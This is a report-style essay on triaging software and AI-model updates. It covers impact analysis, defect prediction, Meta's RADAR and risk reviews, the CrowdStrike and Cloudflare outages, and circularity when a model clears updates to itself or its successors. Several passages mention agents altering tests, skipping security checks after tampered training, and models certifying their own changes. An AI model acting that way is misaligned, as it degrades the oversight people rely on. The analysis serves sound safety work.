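The tax file counts as a correct prediction in every row, although nobody needed a tool to find it. Without it, dependency tracing would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 67%. The third row is usually the best choice when a missed effect is much worse than a wasted check, as in triage.

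Dependency tracing can also predict far more effects than a change really has. Jönsson and Lindvall draw a system of six connected parts in which following the links far enough leads from every part to every other, so the list of possible effects includes the whole system. Engineers can stop after a fixed number of links, or follow only the kinds of link that usually pass changes on, but either way they may miss a real effect.

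Mining a system's change history picks up connections that don't appear in the code, but it works poorly for anything new. *Exploring the Effects of History Length and Age on Mining Software Change* describes mining as a way to use developers' knowledge of a system, which leaves traces in commit comments and bug reports.

### What experienced developers foresee

*How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change* (Lindvall and Sandahl, 1998) describes a four-year study of a project at the telecoms company Ericsson. Before design work on a release began, developers listed the classes (units of code) they expected to change for each new requirement. This was part of their normal work, because Ericsson used the lists to estimate costs and choose requirements. Jönsson and Lindvall give the totals for a system of 136 classes.

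| | Changed | Unchanged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted to change | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Not predicted to change | 64 | 42 | 106 |
| Total | 94 | 42 | 136 |

Every class the developers named did change, so their precision was 100%, but their recall was only 32%. Some of the gap may reflect changed plans, since they did not have to build each requirement the way they had first proposed. Even so, nearly all the errors were underestimates.

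For individual requirements, the number of classes that changed ranged from exactly the number the developers predicted to seven times as many, so a manager could not have corrected the estimates by multiplying them all by three. Some requirements that had looked small turned out to be large, and vice versa. For triage, this is worse than a consistent underestimate, because triage depends on putting changes in roughly the right order.

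Asking the developers how confident they were would not have helped much. In *Traceability aspects of impact analysis in object-oriented systems*, Lindvall and Sandahl (1998) found that the engineers claimed to be sure how many classes would change and were unsure only about the hours of work. Jönsson and Lindvall recommend asking for an optimistic and a conservative estimate, and learning from past projects where the truth tends to fall between them. They add that a conservative estimate covers so much of the system that developers often refuse to believe it.

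### What a program's own behaviour reveals

Tools that analyze a program as it runs have a different weakness. In dynamic impact analysis, a tool runs the program's tests before the change and records the order in which its methods (named blocks of code) run. It then lists every method that runs or resumes after the changed one as possibly affected. *A Comprehensive Study of the Predictive Accuracy of Dynamic Change-Impact Analysis* (Cai and Santelices, 2015) gives the example of a program with six methods. When a developer plans to change one of them, the tool lists five as possibly affected. If the change turns one "greater than" sign into "less than", only two methods behave differently, both on the list, so precision is 40% and recall is 100%.

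To measure accuracy on a larger scale, Cai and Santelices made many random changes to Java programs and studied more than 100 changes from software repositories. They ran each program on the same tests before and after every change and compared the values it computed, which showed exactly which methods the change had affected. Average precision was between 38% and 50%. Average recall was about 50% to 56%, except on a set of changes that other researchers had prepared for experiments, where it was 87%.

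The low recall was surprising, since a tool that lists nearly everything should miss little. It was low partly because some methods run only in the changed program. If the old program stopped early and the new one continues, a record of the old program's run cannot include the methods that run after that point. The technique was also less accurate on developers' real changes than on artificial ones.

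### Practice in safety-critical industries

Most safety standards for aircraft, trains and medical devices require this work, but makers have generally not automated it. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) collected 97 valid responses from practitioners who had worked in 28 countries. The survey asked how they worked out what a change would do to the evidence that a system was safe. The table shows the shares who used no tools and who left the whole analysis to a tool. The others had tools that helped them search or that suggested effects for a person to check.

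| What had changed | Fully manual | Fully automatic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | 31.5% | 2.8% |
| Requirements | 40.0% | 1.3% |
| Results of safety analyses | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Safety cases (arguments that the system is safe) | 56.1% | 1.4% |
| Assumptions about operating conditions | 68.1% | 0% |

Automation was least common for operating assumptions. Mishandling a change in such assumptions led to the Ariane 5 rocket accident in 1996. The equivalent for an AI system would be to review a model as a chat assistant and later connect it to a company's payment system. The model is the same, but the evidence for its safety depends on an assumption that is no longer true.

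A third of the survey's respondents had trouble determining a change's effect on safety in most or all of their projects, and only 4.4% never did. More experienced respondents reported only slightly fewer difficulties. The survey is ten years old, so practitioners probably use more automation now, but it is still useful evidence of what careful industries were willing to delegate.

Borg, Wnuk and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System*, tested a tool called ImpRec at a company that makes process automation systems. When a new issue report arrives, ImpRec uses the company's past issues to recommend documents and other non-code items that the fix might affect. In a simulation based on 12 years of issue reports, its top ten recommendations contained about 40% of the true impact. Two development teams on different continents then used the tool,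 and developers said in interviews that they found it valuable. A tool that misses more than half of the impact can evidently still be a good memory aid, provided that a person remains responsible for finding the rest.

### Choosing which tests to run

Large companies have put more automation into the narrower question of which existing tests a change could break. They could simply run every test, but that may take too long when engineers submit thousands of changes.

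Rothermel and Harrold, in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, showed how to skip tests without losing any that matter. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a map of the old program, called a control flow graph, that shows every path execution can take. Record the path that each test follows.
2. Draw the same kind of map for the new program.
3. Follow the two maps together from the start and mark the places where they first differ.
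4. Select every test whose recorded path reaches one of those places.

If 40 of 1,000 tests reach a changed part of the program, the developer runs only those 40. The other 960 would execute the same instructions as before, so their results cannot change. Rothermel and Harrold proved that, under certain conditions, this selection is "safe", meaning that it includes every existing test that can reveal a fault in the new version.

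This kind of guarantee requires tests that behave the same way each time. If a test depends on the clock, a random number or a remote server, its last run doesn't show which code it will run next time. A "safe" selection is also only as good as the full set of tests, so it will miss any fault that no test covers.

Even after Facebook ruled out tests with no connection to the changed code, it had too many left to run on every change. It therefore gave up the guarantee that no failing test would be skipped, and trained a model on past changes and their test results to predict which of the remaining tests would fail. According to *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025), the model used each test's failure history, facts about the changed files such as how many people had worked on them, and the distance between files and tests in the dependency graph.

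*Predictive test selection*, Facebook's own account of its system for choosing which tests to run, reports that the system had been in use for more than a year. The system ran a third of the tests that depended on changed code and caught more than 99.9% of regressions (faults introduced by a change) before other engineers could see them. It could miss up to 5% of individual test failures and still catch nearly all faulty changes, presumably because a faulty change tends to fail several tests and one failure is enough to stop it.

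This is the best result in the field, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Facebook had a huge number of past test results to learn from and could check for the model's mistakes at any time by running the tests that the model had skipped. The 99.9% therefore measures agreement with the full set of tests and does not account for faults that none of the tests would have caught.

Many companies have no archive of past test failures. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) addresses this by also predicting which tests will need to change along with the code, since version history records those changes. The study also notes that the obvious shortcut of running the tests that have failed most often works well but cannot identify a test that is about to fail for the first time.

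### Scoring whole changes

Change-level defect prediction, the closest software equivalent of triage, estimates how likely a commit is to introduce a bug. To label past commits, researchers start from a bug fix, find the lines it altered and trace them back to the commit that introduced them. They then train a predictor on what was known about each commit at the time.

Simple counts are surprisingly informative, among them the number of lines added and the number of developers who have worked on the files. Another common measure is entropy, which describes how widely a change is spread:

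H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of changed lines in file i. If a developer changes 100 lines in a single file, H is 0. If the 100 lines are spread evenly over four files, H is 2, and the change is probably harder to get right.

Language models can use the change itself as well as the counts. In *DRS-OSS*, Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus (2025) adapted Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to take a commit's message, code and 12 such measures and return a probability that the commit contains a bug. They used 106,674 commits from 14 Apache Software Foundation projects, and 28,239 of those commits had introduced bugs. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of the commits and kept the latest 10% for the final test.

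At the chosen threshold, the model caught 84% of the bug-introducing commits, and 49% of its warnings were correct. When the researchers ranked the commits by risk, the top 5% contained 31.5% of the bug-introducing ones, the top 10% contained 50.3% and the top 30% contained 86.4%. These shares are far higher than random selection would give, so the model has predictive skill. For comparison, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) says Meta's risk score aims, for example, to catch 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of all changes.

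However, the two sets of results are not quite consistent. The model's precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 19% of the test commits introduced bugs, so the 5% ranked riskiest could contain at most 26% of the bug-introducing commits. The ranking figures are therefore approximate at best. The researchers acknowledge that Llama's original training data may also have included some of the Apache code.

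It is unclear how much the language model adds. An earlier model, CodeReviewer, had 50% precision and 83% recall, almost the same as the new model, although the new model was better at ranking commits overall. Sayedsalehi and colleagues also give no accuracy figures for the logistic regression and the random forest behind two older public tools, CommitGuru and JITBot. A team choosing a predictor would want that comparison, because a few simple counts take almost no computation.

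The patterns that these predictors learn also gradually stop holding as a project's risky files become stable, its experienced authors leave and its developers adopt new tools. Testing on the latest commits gives a fair estimate of accuracy soon after training, but not of accuracy two years later. *DRS-OSS* includes retraining scripts, but they help only if a team keeps labelling new commits and notices when the scores get worse.

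### What carries over to AI models

No study appears to have tried these methods on an AI developer's record of real model updates, so their value for triage can only be inferred. The clearest difference is that a developer can rule out many effects of a code change but few effects of a change to a model's weights.

Safe test selection saves work because most tests never run the changed code. In an ordinary neural network, every request passes through every layer, so if fine-tuning has adjusted weights throughout the network, every test uses changed weights and Rothermel and Harrold's method would select them all. The certified regions described earlier could provide a comparable guarantee, but so far they work only for small networks and single layers.

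Tracing a change's effects still works for some parts of the system around the model. If a developer replaces the program behind a web-search tool, conversations that never call the tool will not be affected. An adapter that the server loads for one customer cannot affect other customers. But a new system prompt can affect every conversation, because the model reads it each time. So can the description of a new tool, even in conversations where the model never uses the tool. Sorting updates by whether their effects can be proven to be limited would probably work better than sorting them by size.

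Where nobody can trace a path from the change to the test, researchers choose tests by looking at the model's behaviour instead. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares several ways to decide which of a model's answers a person should inspect first. One of them, DeepGini, measures how undecided the model is:

G = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to answer i. With two possible answers, G is 0.5 if the model gives each a probability of 50%, and 0.18 if it gives them 90% and 10%. The first case goes to the inspector before the second. Other measures look for inputs that produce unusual activity inside the network.

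These scores help find likely mistakes, but they do not show whether an answer is right. They also describe one version of a model rather than the difference between two. If an update made a model confidently give harmful advice, G could fall on the requests that most needed inspection.

Labeled examples of harmful updates may also be scarce. The Apache projects supplied more than 28,000 bug-introducing commits to learn from, whereas an AI developer might need years to collect ten harmful updates. Warnings are also less reliable when harmful updates are rare. Judging from its results, the Apache model wrongly flags about 21% of harmless commits. If a triage model had the same error rates and 10 of 1,000 updates were harmful, it would flag about 8 harmful updates and 205 harmless ones. Only 4% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 49% for the Apache commits.

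That might still be worth having, since 4% is above the 2% threshold used earlier. But the developer would need to explain to its staff why 24 of every 25 full reviews find nothing.

Hidden failures are a bigger problem than rare ones. A commit is labelled as buggy when someone fixes the bug, usually because it annoyed somebody. If an update makes a model slightly worse at responding to people in crisis, nobody may ever connect the results with the update. The update would then enter the training data as harmless, and the triage model would learn to clear others like it. Ordinary software has this problem too, since security flaws can go unnoticed for years, but most software bugs are easier to see.

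A developer could partly avoid the shortage of labels by predicting something more common than harm, as the study of test selection without failure data does. For example, a triage model could learn to predict which evaluation scores an update will move by more than a set amount. Every tested update would then provide a label for each evaluation. Duan's predictor of stale probes took this approach, but it had trouble with unfamiliar models, much as defect predictors become less accurate over time.

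The findings about people probably carry over best to model updates, since they depend little on what is being changed. Engineers who file a change record for one are likely to name real effects but leave out many others, as the Ericsson developers did, so triage should treat their list as a minimum.

AI developers also have some advantages over software teams, mainly that they can often measure an update's effects instead of predicting them. They can replay past conversations through both versions of the model, much as OpenAI does in deployment simulation. Software teams can also run two versions side by side, but someone usually has to write each test and specify the correct result, whereas users of a chat service supply new test inputs all day. Running both versions also avoids a problem that Cai and Santelices found, in which a record of the old program omits anything that only the new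 one does.

Another advantage is that AI developers can make harmful updates on purpose. Fine-tuning a small model on bad data takes little compute, so a developer could produce hundreds of updates with known faults and use them to train and test a triage model. Cai and Santelices did something similar with their random changes to Java programs, but the technique they studied was less accurate on developers' real changes than on artificial ones. A triage model that does well on planted faults may therefore do worse on the updates engineers submit.

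## What happened when companies let automated systems clear changes?

Meta has let an automated system approve hundreds of thousands of changes to its software, and reports far fewer incidents from them than from other changes. It has also automated much of its review of product risks, but has not published error rates. Neither system sorts updates to AI models, but in both cases Meta let software help decide what people don't need to review. Outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare show how this can go wrong when a change goes through a faster process because of its category.

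### How RADAR chooses changes

Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) because its engineers were producing code faster than their colleagues could read it. Adams and colleagues report that changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and attribute more than 80% of that growth to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

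RADAR applies different rules to code changes depending on their source. Some changes come from scripts that rewrite code in bulk. Others come from RACER, a coding agent that follows runbooks, which are preset prompts for jobs such as removing code that no longer runs.

| Source of the change | Risk-score limit | Language-model review | Main extra conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script with fixed rules | None | None | People approve the script once |
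| Script that uses a language model | Yes | Yes | People vet the script's configuration |
| RACER runbook | Safest 50% for trusted runbooks, safest 20% for others | Yes | Clean record, daily cap, denylist |
| Human engineer | Safest 5% by default | Yes | Eligible author, no blocked files or phrases |

The rules for runbooks are the most detailed. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook's changes must have caused no production incidents, and engineers must have reverted or rejected few of them. The runbook must also have made enough changes for this record to be meaningful. Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, which keeps it from flooding the queue and limits the damage if it starts making bad changes. A denylist permanently blocks specific runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such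 as "test", so that an agent cannot alter Meta's tests without a person seeing the change.

Some code is off limits to both agents and engineers, including open-source code and code covered by US financial reporting law. A change that passes these rules receives a Diff Risk Score, a machine-learned estimate of how likely it is to cause an incident. Meta sets its score limits as percentiles, so a limit of P20 allows only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores.

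A language model then reads the code. It sorts the safe parts of the change by type, such as formatting, comments and added tests, and flags signs of risk, such as bugs, security holes and large structural changes. It approves the change only if every part fits a safe type and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, the change goes to a person.

Approved changes from agents and scripts take effect after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. An engineer whose change passes can release it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also passes a stricter set of checks, no colleague has to review it.

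A change must pass every check that applies to it, but groups within Meta can set their own limits. One group set its limit for automated changes so loosely that the risk score had practically no effect, which left more of the decision to the language model.

### What RADAR's record shows

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes by the time of the paper and merged 331,720 of them into Meta's main body of code. At its busiest it reviewed 25,000 a day. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Adams and colleagues calculate both rates over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including roughly 200,000 that it did not merge.

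Differences this large are not due to chance, but they don't show that dropping human review is safe, because Meta chose these changes for their low risk. Suppose a company's engineers make a million changes, half of them trivial, and people review them all. The trivial half causes 20 incidents and the other half causes 2,000. An automated system then replaces the human reviewers for the trivial half, and incidents there double to 40. The automated changes now have one fiftieth the incident rate of the rest, the same ratio that Meta reports, even though dropping human review doubled their incidents.

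The company in this example might still be pleased, because its total incidents have risen by only 1% and its reviewers have half as many changes to read. If they use the time saved to examine the riskier half more closely, the total could even fall. That may have happened at Meta, but the published ratios are not enough to confirm it.

A fairer test would take changes that RADAR had approved and send a random half to human reviewers anyway. But with the incident rates in the example, Meta would need almost 600,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

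Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and that the mix of eligible changes may have shifted as the system expanded. They also note that engineers sometimes revert a change as a precaution, or fix a fault without declaring an incident. When several changes land close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a problem.

According to one footnote in the paper, experts examined all the incidents by hand, and none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This seems to mean the experts thought a reviewer would not have caught any of them. The footnote is useful evidence about what human review would have added, but the experts were judging in hindsight and the paper does not give the number of incidents.

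*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about two in a thousand changes at Meta cause outages. If changes outside RADAR had that rate, the 535,290 changes that RADAR reviewed would have caused roughly 21 incidents. Even if reviewers would have caught none of those 21, they might still catch up to about 13% of such incidents in the long run.

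Meta also relaxed RADAR's limits while it was in use. At first, only the safest quarter of changes by risk score could qualify, and later the safest half could. After the switch, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues write that safety stayed stable, but they give a single incident ratio for all the changes and no approval rate from before the switch, so readers cannot check how the looser limit affected incidents or approvals.

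They also report a fall of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change. No time can fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that changes reviewed by people took 3.3 or 4.3 times as long. A clearer figure is the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review, which was 35% lower.

An AI developer could copy the rule about track records, but it would have far less data than Meta, where a RACER runbook with a high daily cap can produce about 150 changes in a morning. If the developer retrained a safety classifier every week and none of the first 52 versions did any harm, the true share of harmful versions could still be almost 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the share was below 2%, the developer would need about 150 harmless versions in a row, which would take nearly three years of weekly updates.

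### What a risk score leaves behind

The table shows what would happen with 100,000 changes if two in every thousand caused an incident. It uses the example figures that Adams and colleagues give for the Diff Risk Score, in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

| | Changes | Cause an incident | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% |
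| Cleared | 90,000 | 80 | 0.09% |
| Total | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% |

A flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as a cleared one. With recall r and flag rate f, this ratio is

(r/f) / [(1 − r)/(1 − f)] = (0.6/0.1) / (0.4/0.9) = 13.5

The score is therefore good at ranking changes, but the cleared group still contains 40% of the changes that cause incidents. Almost 99% of the flagged changes are harmless.

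The 60% in this example may be optimistic. Liu and colleagues, also at Meta, write that a version of the score based on a language model caught "over 40%" of outages by flagging the riskiest 10% of changes. At exactly 40%, the ratio falls to 6 and the cleared group contains 120 of the 200 harmful changes. An AI developer that fully reviewed only the riskiest 10% of updates on such a score would miss more harmful updates than it caught.

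RADAR uses the score more cautiously, clearing only low-scoring changes and adding other checks. How much this helps depends on how many incidents come from low-scoring changes, which Adams and colleagues do not report.

Engineers who receive a warning also want to know what is wrong with their change. Liu and colleagues highlighted the blocks of code that the model weighted most heavily. The top two blocks covered the lines that experts blamed for the outage in 53.85% of cases, and developers had to read only about a quarter of the changed lines. This could help a reviewer decide where to start, but one who read only the highlighted code would often miss the fault.

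Amazon's Prime Video could use a risk score to relax its ban on software changes during major live broadcasts, such as American football games. The ban covers all changes, although only about 5% of changes cause incidents. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that had not. Their best version flagged about 127 changes, of which 117 (92.6%) were risky. It cleared 32 other risky changes, which gave it a recall of 78.8%. A flagged change was more than 80 times as likely to be risky as a cleared one.

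These results probably overstate how well the classifier would do in practice, given how much better they are than Meta's. Kurup and colleagues split their data at random instead of by date, so the classifier learned from some changes that engineers made after the ones it was tested on. The researchers also left out harmful changes that they couldn't confidently link to an incident, which may have excluded the more obscure failures. They have not yet run the classifier during live events, and they intend it to flag changes for people to review, without blocking any itself.

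They also asked language models to judge the same changes directly. With six labelled examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 77.9% of the risky changes, almost as many as the classifier, but only 15.7% of its warnings were correct. It would have sent about 740 changes to reviewers instead of 127. Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

A language model was more useful for measuring features of the code, such as complexity, which the classifier then combined into a verdict. Measures of the code's structure predicted risk much better than the number of lines changed did. This agrees with the evidence from model updates that the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm.

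### Human review that faded under pressure

Meta designed RADAR to replace some human review, but at another company human review shrank mainly because reviewers could not keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, and they did within ten months. The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

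| Share of changes with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, but the number they approved without comment had roughly doubled by the end. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

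Quality did not drop suddenly afterwards. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. Engineers also revert a change only when someone notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code.

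Other studies suggest this company is not unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review in AI developers' open-source projects became less common as signs of automation increased. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

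He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer read. This is a good argument for explicit triage. Without it, overloaded reviewers will still sort changes, but nobody will have chosen the criteria or recorded the results.

### Meta's reviews of product risk

Code reviewers look mostly for faults in software. Meta's product-risk reviewers consider whether a new feature could violate people's privacy, harm children or spread false information, which is closer to what a safety reviewer asks about an AI model. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Their account, based on internal documents, describes the new process roughly as follows:

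1. The team that is building a feature fills in a questionnaire about it.
2. In most cases the team immediately receives an "instant decision", which lists the areas of risk and what the team must do about them.
3. The team itself confirms that it has met the requirements, and then launches the feature.

Previously, risk assessors had to approve a feature before it could reach Meta's billions of users. Under the new process, people would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team, which had the most to gain from a quick launch, would decide whether to request a human review.

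Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing the results for projects that people did not assess. Internal documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. According to Sherman, people write rules ahead of time and a system then applies them. For example, the system might require a new product to follow standard rules for deleting data. Anything the rules do not cover goes to a person.

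Both accounts can be true. If people write a rule and software applies it to a thousand projects, people have set the policy, but nobody has looked at most of the projects. This works well as long as the rule fits each project and the questionnaire captures the important facts. Sherman's description is reassuring about who writes the rules, but it doesn't explain how Meta would discover that a team had described a risky project as an ordinary one.

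Zvika Krieger, once Meta's director of responsible innovation, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable, arguing that companies need more AI if they want to work both quickly and well, provided that people check it.

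The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, raised a different objection. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argued that a model trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve the same kinds of harmful product again. This is a serious problem for any triage model that learns from old decisions instead of outcomes. It matters less if Meta's system mostly applies written rules, as Sherman said it does, although rules can also preserve old mistakes. They also claimed that AI cannot identify new risks because it only repeats patterns. That is too strong, since a language model can reason about a product unlike any in its training data, but Meta has not shown how reliably its system does so.

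Meta continued the change in October 2025, when it cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them later, but people would still review updates with high or new risks. Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for Meta's products, told staff that technology could now handle routine work.

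*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026) describes a Meta programme that conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. In most cases AI does a first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact projects. The goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti writes that the programme finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently, but provides no error rates or audit results. After nearly a year of automated reviews, the public could not tell whether Meta was missing more or fewer risks than before.

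### Failures on the quick route

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a small update that crashed Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two release routes. One was for new versions of the program, which underwent automated and manual tests, then went to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

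The July update went through a quicker release process. It was a data file that specified which suspicious activity the program should look for, and CrowdStrike classed such files as configuration, not code. An automated validator checked each file, but CrowdStrike did not release them in stages.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of file whose definition called for 21 inputs, when the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the files in CrowdStrike's tests accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The July file was the first that needed a particular value there. The validator checked the file as if the program would supply all 21 inputs, and passed it. On customers' computers, the program tried to read the missing 21st value, and Windows crashed.

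CrowdStrike trusted the new file partly because it had released four earlier files of this type without trouble. Four successes are weak evidence, since a process that failed half the time would produce four in a row about 6% of the time. They provided no evidence about the 21st input, because none of those files had used it. Meta's rule about a runbook's past 60 days has a similar weakness, because a clean record may be weak evidence of how the runbook will handle a kind of code it has not dealt with before.

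CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but ten days after the crash about 1% of its Windows installations were still offline. It has since added tests for every new file and a check on the number of inputs. It also releases the files in stages, starting with a small group of computers.

Something similar happened at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were increasing how much data its firewall could examine, to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. According to Cloudflare (2025), the engineers introduced this change gradually and noticed during the rollout that an internal testing tool did not support the new limit. They thought the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds.

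Switching off the tool exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years in an older part of the network. For about 25 minutes, the sites of customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned error messages. The engineers had followed the standard procedure for turning off a rule, but nobody had used it on this kind of rule before. Cloudflare had sent this change straight to the whole network because it seemed trivial, although it had used a safer route for the larger change.

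People, not an automated system, chose that route, but a triage model that relied on the engineers' description would probably have made the same choice. Cloudflare already knew that the fast system was dangerous and was reviewing it after another outage less than three weeks earlier, but had not finished the repairs.

Both companies had a good reason for a quick route, because attackers can exploit a new weakness while a security company is still testing its response. Gradual release lets a company keep most of that speed. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had extended it to most configuration changes, and software monitors each release and automatically reverses it if problems appear. Cloudflare also uses AI to check all its code against written engineering rules, and a person does an extra review when the AI finds a possible violation. Cloudflare does not describe letting the AI waive any human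 review.

An AI developer could likewise release every cleared update to a small share of users before everyone else. This would work best for failures that show up quickly in automated monitoring, such as crashes or garbled answers. It would work less well for an update like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which its first users liked.

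## Is it circular for a model to judge updates to itself or its successors?

It can be, depending on which model judges which. Meta's RADAR sorts changes to ordinary software, but a triage model at an AI developer might sort changes to the very model it runs on. The problem arises in three situations:

- A model judges an update to itself. For example, a developer asks its deployed assistant to read the change record for the assistant's own new adapter. If the developer loads the adapter first, the update alters the judge as well as the product.
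- A fully reviewed model judges its successor. The version that passed review in spring helps decide how closely anyone examines the summer version.
- The triage model itself changes. The developer rewrites its prompt, moves its threshold or retrains it, and then has to decide how much review that change needs.

### The circularity argument

The argument against all of these arrangements goes as follows:

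1. A clearance is worth only as much as the reliability of the model that gives it.
2. The evidence for that reliability comes from an earlier review of the model.
3. An update that gets only a light review brings in changes that the earlier review did not cover.
4. If the updated model then becomes the judge, its verdicts rest on a review of a different model.

After many rounds, the main evidence for trusting the current judge is a series of verdicts from earlier judges, and most of those judges never had a full review either.

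Suppose each clearance is right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all n clearances in a chain are right is then qⁿ. If q is 99%, that chance is about 90% for 10 clearances, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100. For a 95% chance that all 50 are right, q would have to be about 99.9%. A q of 99% is not especially pessimistic, since 79 of the 80 updates that triage cleared in the earlier example with 100 updates were harmless.

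A model can wrongly clear one update and still judge later ones well. For example, the update could make it flatter its users without affecting how well it reads change records. But some updates would damage the model's judgement and make further false clearances more likely. If the first false clearance lowered the model's accuracy on all later updates from 99% to 90%, the expected number of false clearances among 50 updates would rise from 0.5 to about 1.4.

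Inherited faults can also persist. In the experiment mentioned earlier, an agent learned from tampered tasks to skip a security check. Pu and colleagues note that later versions kept producing insecure code even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

In some published reviews, the decision to clear a new model already rests partly on the clearance of an earlier one, although people approve each decision. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.8 partly by comparing it with Claude Mythos Preview, and concluded that the new model did not advance the frontier of capability. A LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that Anthropic should not simply have applied the older model's risk profile to Opus 4.8, which had scored higher than Mythos on two biology tests.

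In its review of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also relied on its earlier finding that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. When Anthropic later raised the risk rating for Fable 5.1 because of recent incidents, it cast some doubt on that finding and on the judgements that relied on it. If a developer records which reviews each clearance depends on, it will know which clearances to re-examine when it revises a rating.

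### Breaking the chain

The first premise holds for clearances but not for warnings. If a model flags an update and attaches a conversation in which the new version gives dangerous advice, a person can check that conversation regardless of the model's track record. A clearance usually comes with no such evidence, because it means only that the model found no problem. The main exception is a clearance backed by a mathematical proof, which a separate program can check.

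The second premise conflates being safe with being good at spotting risky updates. A chat model has to behave well in millions of conversations, some of them with people trying to trick it, while a triage model only has to recognise that a change looks risky. Judging may therefore be easier than being safe. A developer can also measure triage skill directly by giving the model old updates whose effects are known. Conversely, a model can pass a full review and still be bad at triage.

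The fourth step is the easiest to block because a developer does not have to let cleared models become judges. To keep unreviewed changes out of its judges, the developer can give one triage model a full review, freeze its weights, prompt and threshold, and use it until a replacement has also passed a full review.

However, freezing the judge does not protect the product. If the frozen judge clears 50 product updates one at a time, the chance that all 50 are harmless is still 61%. As with gradual drift, the developer should therefore have the judge compare the newest version with the reference model. The newest version's safety then depends on one verdict instead of 50, provided the judge is as accurate about large differences as small ones. It probably won't be, but large differences are also more likely to trigger a full review.

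Each full review restarts the count of clearances, and triage triggers some of these reviews by flagging updates. If triage flags a fraction f of updates, it clears an average of (1 − f)/f updates between full reviews, which is four at a flag rate of 20% and 49 at 2%. Each review has to cover the whole model, because reviewing only the latest change would leave the inherited ones unexamined.

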